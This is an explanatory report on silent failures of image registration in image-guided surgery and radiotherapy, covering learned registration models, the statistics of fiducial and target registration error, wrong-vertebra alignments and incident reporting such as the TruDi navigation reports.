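# Detecting silent failures of learned models in image-guided surgery and radiotherapy, and what carries over to other AI systems

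## Image registration and how it guides surgery and radiotherapy

Image registration computes the mapping from each point in one image, or on a patient, to the same anatomical point in another image. Surgery and radiotherapy depend on it because doctors plan on a scan and then treat a body that has moved since. Registration converts a tumour's position from the coordinates of the scan to those of the treatment room. If it is wrong, the drill or beam goes to the wrong place, sometimes with nothing unusual on the screen. Neural networks now do part of this work, either by predicting the mapping or by drawing the organ outlines that guide it.

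The word "registration" probably comes from printing, as Hammoudeh and Dupont (2023) suggest. A colour press prints cyan, magenta, yellow and black one after another, and if the paper slips in between, the picture shows offset copies. Engineers still call the image they warp the "moving" image and the one that stays put the "fixed" image. Errors are harder to see in two scans of a living body taken weeks apart than on a misprinted page, because the scans never overlap perfectly even when the mapping is right.

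### In the operating room

The jaw operation in *Patient-specific dynamic reference frame for navigation-assisted surgery in mandible* (2025) follows the usual steps. The team starts with a CT scan taken before surgery. In the operating room, they fix a small frame with reflective spheres to the patient's lower teeth so that it moves with the jaw. An infrared tracker follows both the frame and a hand-held probe. The surgeon then uses the probe to touch five fiducials, which are markers or anatomical points that the team can locate both in the scan and on the patient.

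The software now has five pairs of positions, pᵢ in the room and qᵢ in the scan. It looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimize the sum of the squared distances |R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ|². Together, R and t are the registration. Brain surgeons often sample points on the patient's surface as well, and *Multimodal HSI-MRI system for tumor delineation in neurosurgical guidance* (2026) imitates this on a test object. In that paper, the software pairs each sampled point with the closest point in the scan, moves the whole set to fit, and repeats both steps until the fit stops changing.

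From then on, the surgeon follows the instrument's position on the scan. Medtronic's Stealth AXiS system for spine surgery shows the tracked tool's tip and direction on the patient's images, next to the planned path, according to the US device regulator FDA (2026). In bench tests under a demanding configuration, its mean error was at most 2 mm in position and 2 degrees in angle. Those figures are for a device that is working properly. If the registration is wrong on the day of surgery, the screen shows the tool in the wrong place.

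### On the treatment couch

Radiotherapy spreads the dose over several sessions, called fractions, and the patient has to lie in the planned position each time. The team plans the treatment on a CT scan, called the planning CT. Before a session, the treatment machine takes a cone-beam CT (CBCT) by rotating an X-ray source around the patient. Software registers the CBCT to the planning CT, and the team uses the difference in position to decide how far to move the couch.

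*Implementing a breast proton therapy service* (2026) describes the image registration steps at a breast proton clinic. A radiation therapist marks the region to match, the software computes three shifts and three rotations, and the therapists inspect the overlay before applying the correction. They may shift the couch by up to 1 cm and turn it by up to 2 degrees. Two X-ray images at right angles then confirm that the couch moved as instructed.

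The choice of region affects the match. For brain patients in *Clinical validation of using a commercial synthetic-computed tomography solution* (2025), the operator's box included the skull but not the neck, which bends independently and would skew the match. Clinics also differ in how much they leave to the software. In *Clinical application of cone beam CT in intensity‐modulated radiotherapy* (2025), a study of patients with thyroid eye disease, an oncologist adjusted the automatic bone match slice by slice in three planes, and a therapist, a physicist and an oncologist all signed before the couch moved.

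### Rigid, deformable and 2D/3D registration

The jaw, breast and brain examples all use rigid registration, which only shifts and rotates the image, so six numbers describe the whole mapping. This works well for a skull or a single vertebra, and for corrections made by moving the treatment couch, which cannot bend the patient. It works poorly for a liver. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* (2026) points out that organs deform during surgery while the digital model keeps its shape.

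Deformable registration lets tissue stretch and bend by assigning a displacement to every point of the image. This takes millions of numbers, compared with six for rigid registration, and the two images seldom contain enough information to determine them all. The method therefore needs another constraint, usually an assumption that tissue moves smoothly.

In 2D/3D registration, the surgeon has a CT scan and a flat X-ray taken during the operation. The software simulates the X-ray that the CT would produce from a guessed position, compares it with the real one and corrects the guess. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions* (Unberath, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that depth is hard to recover because an X-ray collapses everything along the beam onto one plane. The paper reviews 48 learning-based methods published between 2012 and early 2021.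 Of these, 38 worked from a single view, and only four dealt with verifying the result. Some clinical systems avoid the depth problem by adding hardware. In *Computer‐Assisted Hip Arthroscopy for Portal Establishment and Suture Anchor Placement* (2026), surgeons put a device with 11 known points into the X-ray's field of view to give the software markers to find.

### Searching for the mapping, or predicting it

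A classical program runs a new search for each pair of images. It starts from a rough guess at the mapping, applies it to the moving image, and scores how closely the result resembles the fixed image. It then keeps adjusting the mapping until the score stops improving. One common score, mutual information, measures how well the brightness in one image predicts the brightness in the other, which helps when one image is a CT and the other an MRI. The clinical CBCT software in *Evaluation of the system accuracy of frameless stereotactic radiosurgery* (2025) offered two scores, one that fits bone to bone and one that compares grey values.

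Unberath and colleagues note that similarity scores follow the true error only when the guess is already close to the correct alignment. From further away, the search may settle on a false optimum. The method's capture range is how far off the starting guess can be before this happens. Users often supply the starting guess by hand to keep it within that range.

A learned registration model moves the search into training. Engineers show a neural network many pairs of images and adjust its weights until the mappings that it produces score well. Given a new patient, the network outputs a mapping in one pass. Modern networks often run in real time with accuracy comparable to classical methods, and on some benchmarks better, according to Tian, Hu and Iglesias (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Pretrained Medical Image Registration Models via Transformation Equivariance*. The usual training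 loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

loss = D(M∘φ, F) + λ · S(φ)

Here M is the moving image, F the fixed image and φ the mapping the network predicts. M∘φ is the warped moving image.

- D measures dissimilarity, for example the mean squared difference in brightness. It rewards a mapping that makes the two pictures look alike.
- S is a smoothness penalty. It grows when neighbouring points move by very different amounts, so it rewards a mapping that bends gently.
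- λ is a weight that sets the trade between them. With a small λ the network may fold tissue over itself to match the brightness. With a large one it becomes too stiff to follow a bladder that has filled since the planning scan.

Neither term of the loss measures whether the mapping is anatomically correct. Where the liver is a uniform grey, the network can shift tissue sideways by a centimetre with little change in D. Neighbouring vertebrae look alike, so a smooth mapping onto the wrong one can score almost as well as the correct mapping. Where a tumour has shrunk or a gas bubble has appeared in the bowel, part of one image has no counterpart in the other, but the network can still lower the loss by making the images match.

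Classical searches usually minimise the same kind of sum, so this gap existed before neural networks. Some networks learn from example mappings instead, but true mappings for real patients are scarce, and most networks are trained without them. With a network, users lose the warning they get when a classical search fails to converge. Tian and colleagues write that most learned models give little indication of where or when their output is unreliable.

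### FLE, FRE and TRE

A hiker has drawn a route on tracing paper and wants to lay it over a printed map. The hiker has marked four church towers on the tracing paper and lines them up with the same towers on the map.

Each mark sits slightly off its tower because the hand that drew it was unsteady. This error in locating a fiducial is called fiducial localization error (FLE). In surgery it arises twice, once on the scan and once on the patient, and nobody knows its size in a given case. When the hiker slides and turns the paper to get the best overall fit, small gaps remain between the marks and the towers. These gaps are the fiducial registration error (FRE). The hiker is walking to a hut far from any tower, and the distance between the hut on the tracing paper and the hut on the map is the target registration error (TRE).

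TRE is the error that matters to the patient. Measuring it requires points that were not used in the fit. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* (2026), for example, computed the registration from five fiducials and measured TRE at three other points. During an operation, TRE usually cannot be measured because the true position of the target is unknown. The system can still compute FRE, but *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* warns that FRE can mislead the surgeon because it does not account for how far the target is from the markers. This distance matters because a rotation error moves points more the farther they are from the axis. An error of 2 degrees moves a point 100 mm from the axis by about 3.5 mm. Formulas link the three errors, but they describe averages over many registrations and cannot show that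 a particular registration is accurate.

### Margins

Radiotherapy plans include a safety margin for ordinary position errors. The oncologist outlines the clinical target volume (CTV), the tissue to be treated, and software enlarges it by this margin to give the planning target volume (PTV). Clinicians plan the beam to cover the PTV, so the CTV still receives its dose if it is a few millimetres out of position. In *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), the margin was 3 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 5 mm in all other directions.

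A widely used recipe sets the margin at 2.5Σ + 0.7σ. Σ is the spread between patients of the systematic error, which repeats at every session, and σ is the spread of the random error, which changes from day to day. Systematic error gets more weight because it shifts the dose in the same direction each time, so it doesn't average out. With Σ at 1 mm and σ at 2 mm, the margin is 3.9 mm. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* (2026) applies the recipe to the errors that remain after daily CBCT matching.

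The recipe covers the usual spread of errors. Matching to the wrong vertebra causes an error of centimetres, too large for a margin of 4 or 5 mm to cover. Larger margins would irradiate more healthy tissue, so clinics are trying to shrink their margins, which leaves less room for an unnoticed registration error.

### One online adaptive session

Moving the couch cannot help when the target has changed shape. In online adaptive radiotherapy the team redraws the plan at each session, while the patient lies on the table, to fit that day's anatomy. Shirai, Kishi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy*, set out nine steps for Ethos, a CBCT-based system made by Varian:

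1. Therapists position the patient.
2. The machine takes a CBCT.
3. A learned model outlines the "influencers", organs such as the bladder and rectum that push the target around. A therapist or an oncologist reviews and edits the outlines.
4. Deformable registration, which the influencer outlines steer, carries the tumour and CTV outlines from the planning CT to the CBCT. The team can choose to copy them across without bending instead. A clinician reviews the target, and the software adds the margin to make the PTV.
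5. The software computes two plans. The scheduled plan is the original one, recalculated on the day's anatomy, and the adapted plan is newly optimised.
6. The clinical team chooses between them. It picks the adapted plan in roughly 90 to 95% of sessions.
7. A separate program recalculates the dose as a check.
8. A second CBCT shows whether the anatomy has shifted in the meantime.
9. The machine delivers the treatment.

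Steps 3 to 6 typically take 15 to 30 minutes. Centres divide the approvals differently. In *Evaluating intra‐fraction motion and its dosimetric impact in ethos online adaptive radiotherapy* (2025), the adapted plan needed clinical approval from an oncologist and technical approval from a physicist.

One registration in this sequence goes unreviewed. The software needs tissue densities to calculate dose, but an ordinary CBCT shows them poorly, so the software deforms the planning CT to match the day's anatomy and uses the resulting "synthetic CT". *CBCT-based online adaptive radiotherapy of the bladder* (2025) reports that the operator never sees this image. The recalculation in step 7 does little to catch errors in it, because it checks the dose arithmetic but assumes the anatomy is correct. *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Cui, Chan and Zheng, 2026) describes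 newer Ethos machines with better CBCT, which get densities directly from the day's scan and use the planning CT, rigidly registered, only outside the scanner's field of view.

Elekta's Unity, which uses MRI in place of CBCT, lets the team choose how much to adapt. "Adapt-to-Position" uses rigid registration and leaves the outlines unchanged. "Adapt-to-Shape" transfers the outlines by deformable registration, and people then review and correct them. Cui and colleagues cite one hospital where prostate sessions averaged 15 minutes with Adapt-to-Position and 39 minutes with Adapt-to-Shape.

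### What is learned in current products

Learned models do less of the registration in clinics than the research literature might suggest. Duke and Papanikolaou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy*, count image registration among the AI tools already in clinical use, but the registration networks they describe come from research papers. The FDA summary for Stealth AXiS lists two AI functions, a network that outlines vertebrae and another that proposes screw positions by comparing candidates with experts' choices. It does not list the system's automatic registration as an AI function.

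Radiotherapy products show a similar pattern. ARTAssistant, a Chinese product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses deep learning to turn MRI or CBCT images into synthetic CTs, but its rigid and deformable registration compares image intensities, a classical method, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics. The manufacturer compared the registration with that of an older product using normalised mutual information, a similarity score that a registration program can itself optimise, and Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two shapes. Neither measure is a target registration error. A Varian contouring product cleared in March 2026 combines deep-learning outlines with manual and semi-automatic registration (Innolitics, 2026). ART-Plan+ also uses deep learning for its outlines, according to its FDA clearance (FDA, 2025).

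In Ethos, a neural network generates the influencer outlines. The plan optimiser works through a ranked list of clinical goals, but can also use predictions from RapidPlan, a model built from earlier patients' plans. These five products don't cover the whole market, and Cui and colleagues caution that manufacturers only partly disclose their algorithms.

A classical registration step can still inherit a learned model's mistakes. *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* (2025), a review of more than 1000 pelvic sessions, reports that the AI outlines play a key role in Ethos's deformable registration. In a prostate study that Cui and colleagues summarise, staff had to correct the target in 11% of sessions with a workflow built on five influencer outlines, compared with 51 to 61% with other workflows. But if the network misdraws the rectum and the reviewer misses the error,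 the registration can put the target in the wrong place.

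## What counts as a silent failure

Tian and colleagues write of "silent misregistrations", which can go unnoticed until late in clinical or research work. Whether a particular error belongs in that class depends on four conditions:

1. The output is wrong by more than the task can tolerate.
2. It looks plausible to the people who review it.
3. Neither the system nor any separate check raises a signal.
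4. Someone acts on it.

An error within tolerance is harmless, but the tolerance has to be measured at the target. Luximon, Neylon and colleagues (2024), in *Results of an AI-Based Image Review System to Detect Patient Misalignment Errors*, searched the CBCT records of two American radiotherapy centres. They counted only shifts of more than about 1 cm at the target, enough to leave part of the tumour underdosed. In three sessions of one patient's liver treatment, the spine was misaligned by a whole vertebra, but the reviewers did not count these as errors because the treated volume lined up reasonably well. The patient's left lung had collapsed since the planning scan, and the two scans may have been taken at different points in the breathing cycle. Aligning to the correct vertebra would probably have moved the beam off the target.

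A failure is visible if the program crashes or its output is implausible, as when the overlay puts the liver outside the ribs. Staff then stop and start again. But whether an output looks plausible depends on who is looking and what they look at. *Wrong Vertebral Body Alignment Using Auto-Registration for SBRT*, a case study from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), describes a patient whose lower spine was about to be treated with stereotactic body radiotherapy (SBRT), which delivers radiation in a few large doses. The automatic registration matched the wrong vertebra, and the therapists and a physicist approved the match. The radiation oncologist then came to the machine and noticed that the bones lined up well but the organs around them looked different. The team corrected the position before treating, so this was a near miss.

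It can be harder to say whether there was a signal. In the same case, the couch had to move 3.5 cm from the position given by the patient's skin marks, and nobody investigated why. The size of the move was a clue, but the failure still counts as silent because no alarm or person drew attention to it. An error that sets off a warning is flagged, even if someone dismisses the warning. Amiens University Hospital changed how it positions patients partly so that radiographers would override warnings about the table position less often, according to Isambert (2018), in *Patient repositioning imaging*, a bulletin of the French nuclear safety authority (ASN). The distinction matters because the remedy for a flagged error is a better response to alarms, while a silent one needs a new check.

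### The off-by-one vertebra error

The vertebrae in a spine look alike, so if one scan is shifted along another by the height of a vertebra and its disc, nearly every vertebra lines up with its neighbour. The similarity score therefore has a series of peaks about one vertebra apart, and the correct peak may be only slightly higher than those on either side. A search that starts more than half a vertebra off can settle on the wrong peak. This may have happened in the ASTRO case, where the skin marks were on a mobile patch of skin and gave the software a poor starting position.

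Only features that don't repeat can identify a vertebra. The top of the hip bones, the first or last rib, an oddly shaped vertebra and the surrounding organs can all help. In the ASTRO case, the software compared a small region that was mostly bone and left these features out. French centres reported to ASN that some X-ray fields were too narrow for staff to count the vertebrae. Ribs by themselves are not much help because neighbouring ribs look so alike, as staff at Amiens pointed out.

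But a wider region can skew the match, as it would if it included a brain patient's neck. So radiographers at the Léon Bérard cancer centre in Lyon first run the automatic match over a region large enough to include distinctive bones, then check the overlay zoomed out, and then zoom in on the target.

Luximon and colleagues found seven sessions, in four courses of treatment, that went ahead with the patient aligned to the wrong vertebra. The dose column below gives, in grays (Gy), the dose that covered 95% of the CTV in a misaligned session and the dose prescribed for that session.

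| Treatment | Misaligned sessions | Shift at the CTV | Dose received / prescribed | Already reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 1 of 25 | 2.4 cm | 1.35 / 3.5 Gy | No |
| Stomach | 3 of 21 | 2.2–2.5 cm | 1.00 / 1.8 Gy | No |
| Lung (SBRT) | 1 of 4 | 2.1 cm | 0.13 / 12.5 Gy | Yes |
| Spine | 2 of 25 | 1.85–2.1 cm | 0.22 / 1.8 Gy | Yes |

How much one bad session matters depends on how many sessions are in the course. Over the whole course, the abdominal patient received 86.5 of 87.5 Gy, while the lung patient received 37.5 of 50 Gy. At least two people, including a physician, had reviewed the lung match. In three of the sessions that nobody had reported, the heart also received a considerable dose because of the misalignment.

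In France, ASN warned radiotherapy centres about misidentified vertebrae in 2014, after five reports in eight months. It received 40 more reports for 2015 to 2017, the figure that Luximon and colleagues cite. In Isambert's breakdown of those 40, every event involved at least one session delivered several centimetres off target along the length of the body. Twenty-three events affected a single session, 16 affected between two and ten, and one affected more than ten. On ASN's severity scale, 39 were level 1 and one, a lung treatment in a few large doses, was level 2.

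Thirty-six of the 40 errors occurred with flat X-ray images, which show less anatomy than a CBCT, though this may only reflect how often centres used flat images at the time. The other four occurred with three-dimensional scans. The centres mainly blamed how alike the vertebrae look, but also cited staff's confidence in automatic 3D registration and the need to approve images quickly when a patient was in pain. Radiation oncologists detected 16 of the errors, often while reviewing the images that evening or the next day. By then the patient had received the dose, so errors found this way still count as silent at run time.

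The difficulty comes from the anatomy. Neither Isambert nor ASTRO mentions a neural network, and *How to Prevent Wrong-Site Spine Surgery*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, lists similar-looking vertebrae among the reasons surgeons mistake the spinal level. A learned registration model also has to tell these vertebrae apart.

### Other causes, tested against the definition

The off-by-one error matches the wrong structure and can meet all four conditions as stated. Classifying other registration failures requires more precise definitions of "output" and "wrong".

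The same deformable registration could be safe for one treatment and a failure for another, because it can fit well almost everywhere and badly in one place, such as a small part of the liver. The misfit is a silent failure if the tumour is there, but a harmless error if it is far from the tumour and from any organ the dose could harm. Luximon and colleagues' reviewers saw something similar in rigid matches. In many of the sessions their software flagged, the patient had lost weight, the tumour had shrunk or the bladder had filled differently. The overall alignment was imperfect, but the reviewers judged the target's position acceptable.

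A mapping can also be right when the software computes it and wrong by the time someone uses it. For example, the bladder can fill during a long adaptive radiotherapy session, or a knock can shift the reference frame during surgery and make navigation less accurate. The definition covers these cases only if "wrong" means wrong when someone acts on the mapping.

Tissue that the surgeon has removed is the most awkward case. The scan still shows it, but it is no longer in the patient, so it has no true position from which to measure a target registration error. The mapping may be exact for all the remaining tissue, yet the picture can still be a wrong guide to action, for example if it shows a layer of bone between the drill and a nerve after the surgeon has removed that bone. Surgeons usually know what they have removed, so they often notice that the picture is wrong, and the failure is not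 silent. It becomes silent when they lose track of how much they have removed, or when nearby tissue sinks into the gap and the mapping becomes inaccurate for that tissue too.

Finally, a correct computation can use a wrong input. A navigation system calculates the position of a tool's tip from the position of the markers on its handle and stored measurements of the tool. If those measurements are wrong, the screen shows the tip in the wrong place even when the registration is perfect. A January 2026 recall of spine instruments, listed in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1343-2026* (2026), concerned incorrect geometry where the markers attach. Another recall, listed in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0937-2026*, concerned a surgical guide that named the wrong tool definitions. These count as silent failures only if "output" means what the surgeon sees, which is the sensible reading because the surgeon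 acts on what the screen shows and never sees the registration matrix.

Some faults fit none of these causes but can be just as silent. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0325-2026* (2025) covers an ordinary bug in surgical planning software that could misalign one image layer with another when the user applied a large rotation.

### The TruDi reports

In 2021 Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, its navigation system for sinus surgery. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, February 2026) compared the reports that the FDA received before and after the change. In the about three years that TruDi was on the market without machine learning, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least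 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of these cases the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull.

Two patients who had operations in June 2022 and May 2023 are suing in Texas. Both had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, and the screen showed the instrument somewhere safer, the case would be a silent failure in the full sense. The other suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations. Acclarent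 denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury.

Whether a fault counts as a failure of the learned model depends on what the machine learning does. Acclarent's launch announcement, carried in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, names two features, TruSeg and TruPath. According to Reuters, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the physician chooses. Neither task is registration, so while a badly drawn path could mislead a surgeon, showing an instrument in the wrong place is a different fault, which could come from the registration, the tracking or the tool's stored measurements.

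TruDi's recalls show that such faults can arise without a learned model:

- In September 2023 Acclarent warned customers that one software version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, away from its true position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and does not mention machine learning.
- A July 2024 recall covered suction instruments that had left the factory with incorrect calibration (RegDataLab (2024) reproduces the notice).
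- In October 2025 Integra found that some combinations of an instrument adapter and a patient tracker might not meet the system's specified accuracy, according to RegDataLab (2025).

Nothing in these notices connects them to the two strokes, but they make it hard to read the rise in reports as evidence against the AI features in particular. It also hasn't been established that TruDi's registration failed.

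The public record has grown little since February. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), created in March, is based only on the Reuters story. Morgan & Morgan's *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?* is a law firm's advertisement seeking more clients among patients whose surgeons used TruDi.

### Why reports miss the failures nobody notices

Most of the FDA's device reports go into a public database called MAUDE. As *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains, manufacturers, distributors and hospitals have to report suspected problems, while clinicians and patients may choose to. The number of reports that results is a product of several unknowns:

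reports = uses × failures per use × share noticed × share reported

Reports for TruDi rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, roughly nine times as many per year. A higher failure rate, more operations, or more willingness to report would each produce that rise. The FDA also cautions that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a report may mean only that the device was in use when something went wrong. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of a device for securing grafts in the aorta, could not calculate how often the device caused complications because it had no count of how often surgeons used it. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* likewise concludes that MAUDE as a whole can suggest what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often.

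Silent failures are under-reported mainly because few are noticed, and making reports compulsory does not change that. A surgeon who hits an artery soon learns that something has gone wrong, even if the reason is unclear. But a tumour that receives almost no dose in one radiotherapy session shows no sign of it that day, and if it grows back a year later, it looks like a cancer that resisted treatment. Reports therefore over-represent failures that cause sudden, obvious injury. A navigation error that happens not to damage any important structure will probably never be reported.

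Luximon and colleagues' search gives rare evidence of how many such errors go unreported. It found seven, in about 0.04% of sessions, and staff had reported only three of them. The other four were discovered when software checked the stored images years later. Seven errors are too few for a reliable percentage, and the search may have missed others. Both centres were also well resourced, and the researchers suspect that unreported errors are more common where there are fewer safeguards.

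Some errors go unreported even after someone has noticed them. French radiotherapy departments had declared about 240 significant events a year since 2008, but ASN observed in its report for 2017 that they declared distinctly fewer in 2016 and 2017. ASN thought the most likely reason was reluctance to declare minor events (level 1 or below). Nearly all of the 40 vertebra errors were level 1, so the true number of these errors in those years was probably higher.

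Regulators may soon rely more on this kind of evidence. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments open until October (FDA, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), one idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If that monitoring consisted mainly of incident reports, a device whose errors look plausible could have a better record than one that crashes.

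## Why a good fit does not show that the target is in the right place

Since TRE usually can't be measured during an operation, nearly all surgical navigation systems display the FRE instead, according to Western University's *Errors in Rigid Registration*, a set of course notes. A surgeon who reads an FRE of 0.8 mm is likely to reason like this:

1. The fiducials fit closely, so the team located them accurately.
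2. The team located them accurately, so the registration is accurate.
3. The registration is accurate, so the target is where the screen shows it.

The neurosurgeon Gene Barnett wrote that surgeons naturally want to believe that "what they see is what they get" when images are crisp and errors are given to a hundredth of a millimetre (quoted in Fitzpatrick, 2015, *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*).

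Each of the three steps in this reasoning can fail, because the fit hides part of the localization error, accurately located fiducials can be badly arranged, and a registration that is accurate near the fiducials can be inaccurate at the target.

### The two formulas of 1998

Mathematicians had solved the problem of finding the best fit by 1966, but for the next 25 years error at the target received little attention, as Fitzpatrick recounts. In 1998 J. Michael Fitzpatrick, Jay West and Calvin Maurer of Vanderbilt University published two formulas that relate the three errors. MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a course page from University College London, gives both:

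mean FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × mean FLE²

mean TRE² ≈ (mean FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

The means are averages over many registrations with the same system and the same arrangement of fiducials.

- N is the number of fiducials.
- The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for the principal axes of the arrangement. These are three perpendicular lines through the average position of the fiducials, and one of them runs along the direction in which the fiducials spread out most.
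- d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the target to each axis.
- f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the root-mean-square distances of the fiducials from each axis.

The factor 1 − 2/N comes from counting the components of error. Each of the N fiducials can be off in three directions, which gives 3N components. The fit adjusts three shifts and three rotations to minimize the error, which leaves 3N − 6 components, or 1 − 2/N of the total. With four fiducials, half of the squared error does not appear in the FRE and instead makes the registration's shift and rotation slightly wrong.

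The second formula gives the effect of this absorbed error on the target. The 1 in the brackets represents the wrong shift, which moves every point equally and shrinks as more fiducials are used, because their errors average out. The other terms represent the wrong rotation. Fiducials close to an axis constrain the rotation about it only weakly, so a small f means a large error in the angle. This error moves the target in proportion to its distance d from the axis. TRE is therefore smallest at the centre of the fiducials and grows with distance from it.

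Suppose a surgeon uses four fiducials with a typical FLE of 2 mm:

- The expected FRE is √(0.5 × 4), or 1.4 mm.
- For a target at the centre of the fiducials, every d is zero and the expected TRE is √(4/4), or 1.0 mm.
- For a target on one principal axis, with d = 3f for the other two, the expected TRE is √(1 + (0 + 9 + 9)/3), or about 2.6 mm.

The expected FRE is the same for both targets because the first formula does not depend on the target's position. It does not depend on the arrangement of the fiducials either. Suppose the four fiducials lie almost in a straight line, only 5 mm from it on average, and the target is 50 mm to the side. The expected TRE is then at least 5.9 mm, but the expected FRE is still 1.4 mm.

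Adding fiducials raises the expected FRE but lowers the expected TRE. With ten fiducials instead of four, the expected FRE is 1.8 mm rather than 1.4 mm, and the expected TRE at the centre is 0.6 mm rather than 1.0 mm. A surgeon who drops the worst-fitting fiducial to lower the displayed FRE will therefore usually make the registration less accurate, unless that fiducial had slipped. Barnett summarised the TRE formula as practical advice for surgeons: avoid placing fiducials in a line, use more of them, keep them far apart and centre them on the target.

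The gap at each individual fiducial does not show where the registration is accurate. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, found that accuracy is generally worst near the fiducials that line up best. A fiducial far from the others strongly affects the rotation. If the surgeon touches it in the wrong place, the fit rotates towards that place, which keeps the gap small but builds the error into the registration.

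### Why a low FRE is no better news than a high one

Mean FRE and mean TRE both rise with FLE. If two systems have the same arrangement of fiducials, the one with less localization error will therefore have a lower FRE and a lower TRE on average. This does not show that a patient with a lower FRE than usual also has a lower TRE than usual.

Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved that for a given system with normally distributed fiducial localization error (FLE), every measure of how well the fiducials fit is statistically independent of target registration error (TRE). The proof is to first order, which assumes small errors, but simulations of the exact problem also showed no correlation.

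This result arises because only the six components of error absorbed by the fit move the target, while the remaining components make up the FRE. If the errors are independent, normal and equally large in all directions, the remaining components give no information about the absorbed ones.

In the example with four fiducials, the FRE would vary by chance alone, falling between about 0.6 and 2.2 mm in 95% of registrations. Patients at the low end of that range would have the same average TRE as patients at the high end. Fitzpatrick concluded that surgeons should stop using such measures to judge the registration of the patient they are about to operate on.

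FRE is useful for judging a system. Engineers can average FRE² over many registrations, calculate the FLE from the first formula, and put that into the second to predict the error at a target. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) extends the prediction from an average to a full distribution, so engineers can also estimate how often the error will exceed a limit. But two patients with the same arrangement of fiducials and the same target get the same prediction, even if one registration went well and the other badly.

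It is unclear whether displaying a better statistic would improve decisions. Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, had students play a game in which they registered an image, chose a safety margin and destroyed a simulated tumour. Players lost points for destroying healthy tissue, and more if any of the tumour survived. They scored highest when they knew the actual TRE, which surgeons do not know in practice. With only 100 simulated treatments, none of the differences in score between the displayed statistics was significant.

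### When the errors are not random noise

Real localization errors often violate the proof's assumptions. Optical trackers are about three times less precise in depth than across the camera's view, according to Thompson and colleagues. In 2010, Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick extended the error formulas to errors that differ between fiducials and between directions. FRE and TRE are still independent if the fit weights each measurement by its reliability, but they can be somewhat correlated if it weights all measurements equally.

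The correlation between fiducial registration error (FRE) and target registration error (TRE) seems to be weak. *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* (Shamir and Joskowicz, 2011) showed that the two are uncorrelated for several realistic classes of error, whatever the number and arrangement of the fiducials. In simulations on clinical data, the correlation was still low for errors that only roughly belonged to those classes. The TRE predicted by the 1998 formula tracked the actual error no better than FRE did.

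Thompson and colleagues re-tested the claim with a program that adds errors to fiducials as the user places them. They ran about 200 registrations with equal errors in all directions, 200 with errors three times larger in one direction, and 200 with an extra offset shared by all the fiducials. FRE had no significant relationship with TRE in any of the three sets.

This test is less strict than it appears. The program drew a new FLE for each target, which should raise FRE and TRE together, while each added fiducial moved them in opposite directions. Many of the registrations also shared a target, so they were not independent. Unlike in Shamir and Joskowicz's analysis, the predicted TRE tracked the actual TRE here, probably because the noise and the arrangement varied so much between registrations.

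A shared offset is more worrying for patients. Suppose the stored position of a pointer's tip is wrong by 2 mm, always in the same direction. Every fiducial's measured position is then off by the same 2 mm, so the fit shifts by that amount and the FRE does not change. In Thompson and colleagues' runs with a shared offset, TRE was higher on average and FRE stayed about the same. notebook.community's *Registration Errors, Terminology and Interpretation*, a programming tutorial, shows two extreme cases. Giving every fiducial the same offset produces an FRE of zero and a large TRE, while moving half the fiducials one way and half the other produces a large FRE and a small TRE.

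Western University's notes, however, state that a consistent bias in the pointer does not affect accuracy. That is true if the surgeon navigates with the same pointer at the same angle, because the same offset is then present in both registration and navigation and cancels out, but it does not cancel out when the surgeon switches to a drill.

An off-by-one vertebra error can go unnoticed in the same way. If the surgeon touches the right bony points on the wrong vertebra, the points form nearly the same pattern as those in the scan, so the FRE can be small even when the whole registration is centimetres off. And if someone knocks the reference frame after registration, the screen still shows the FRE from before the knock.

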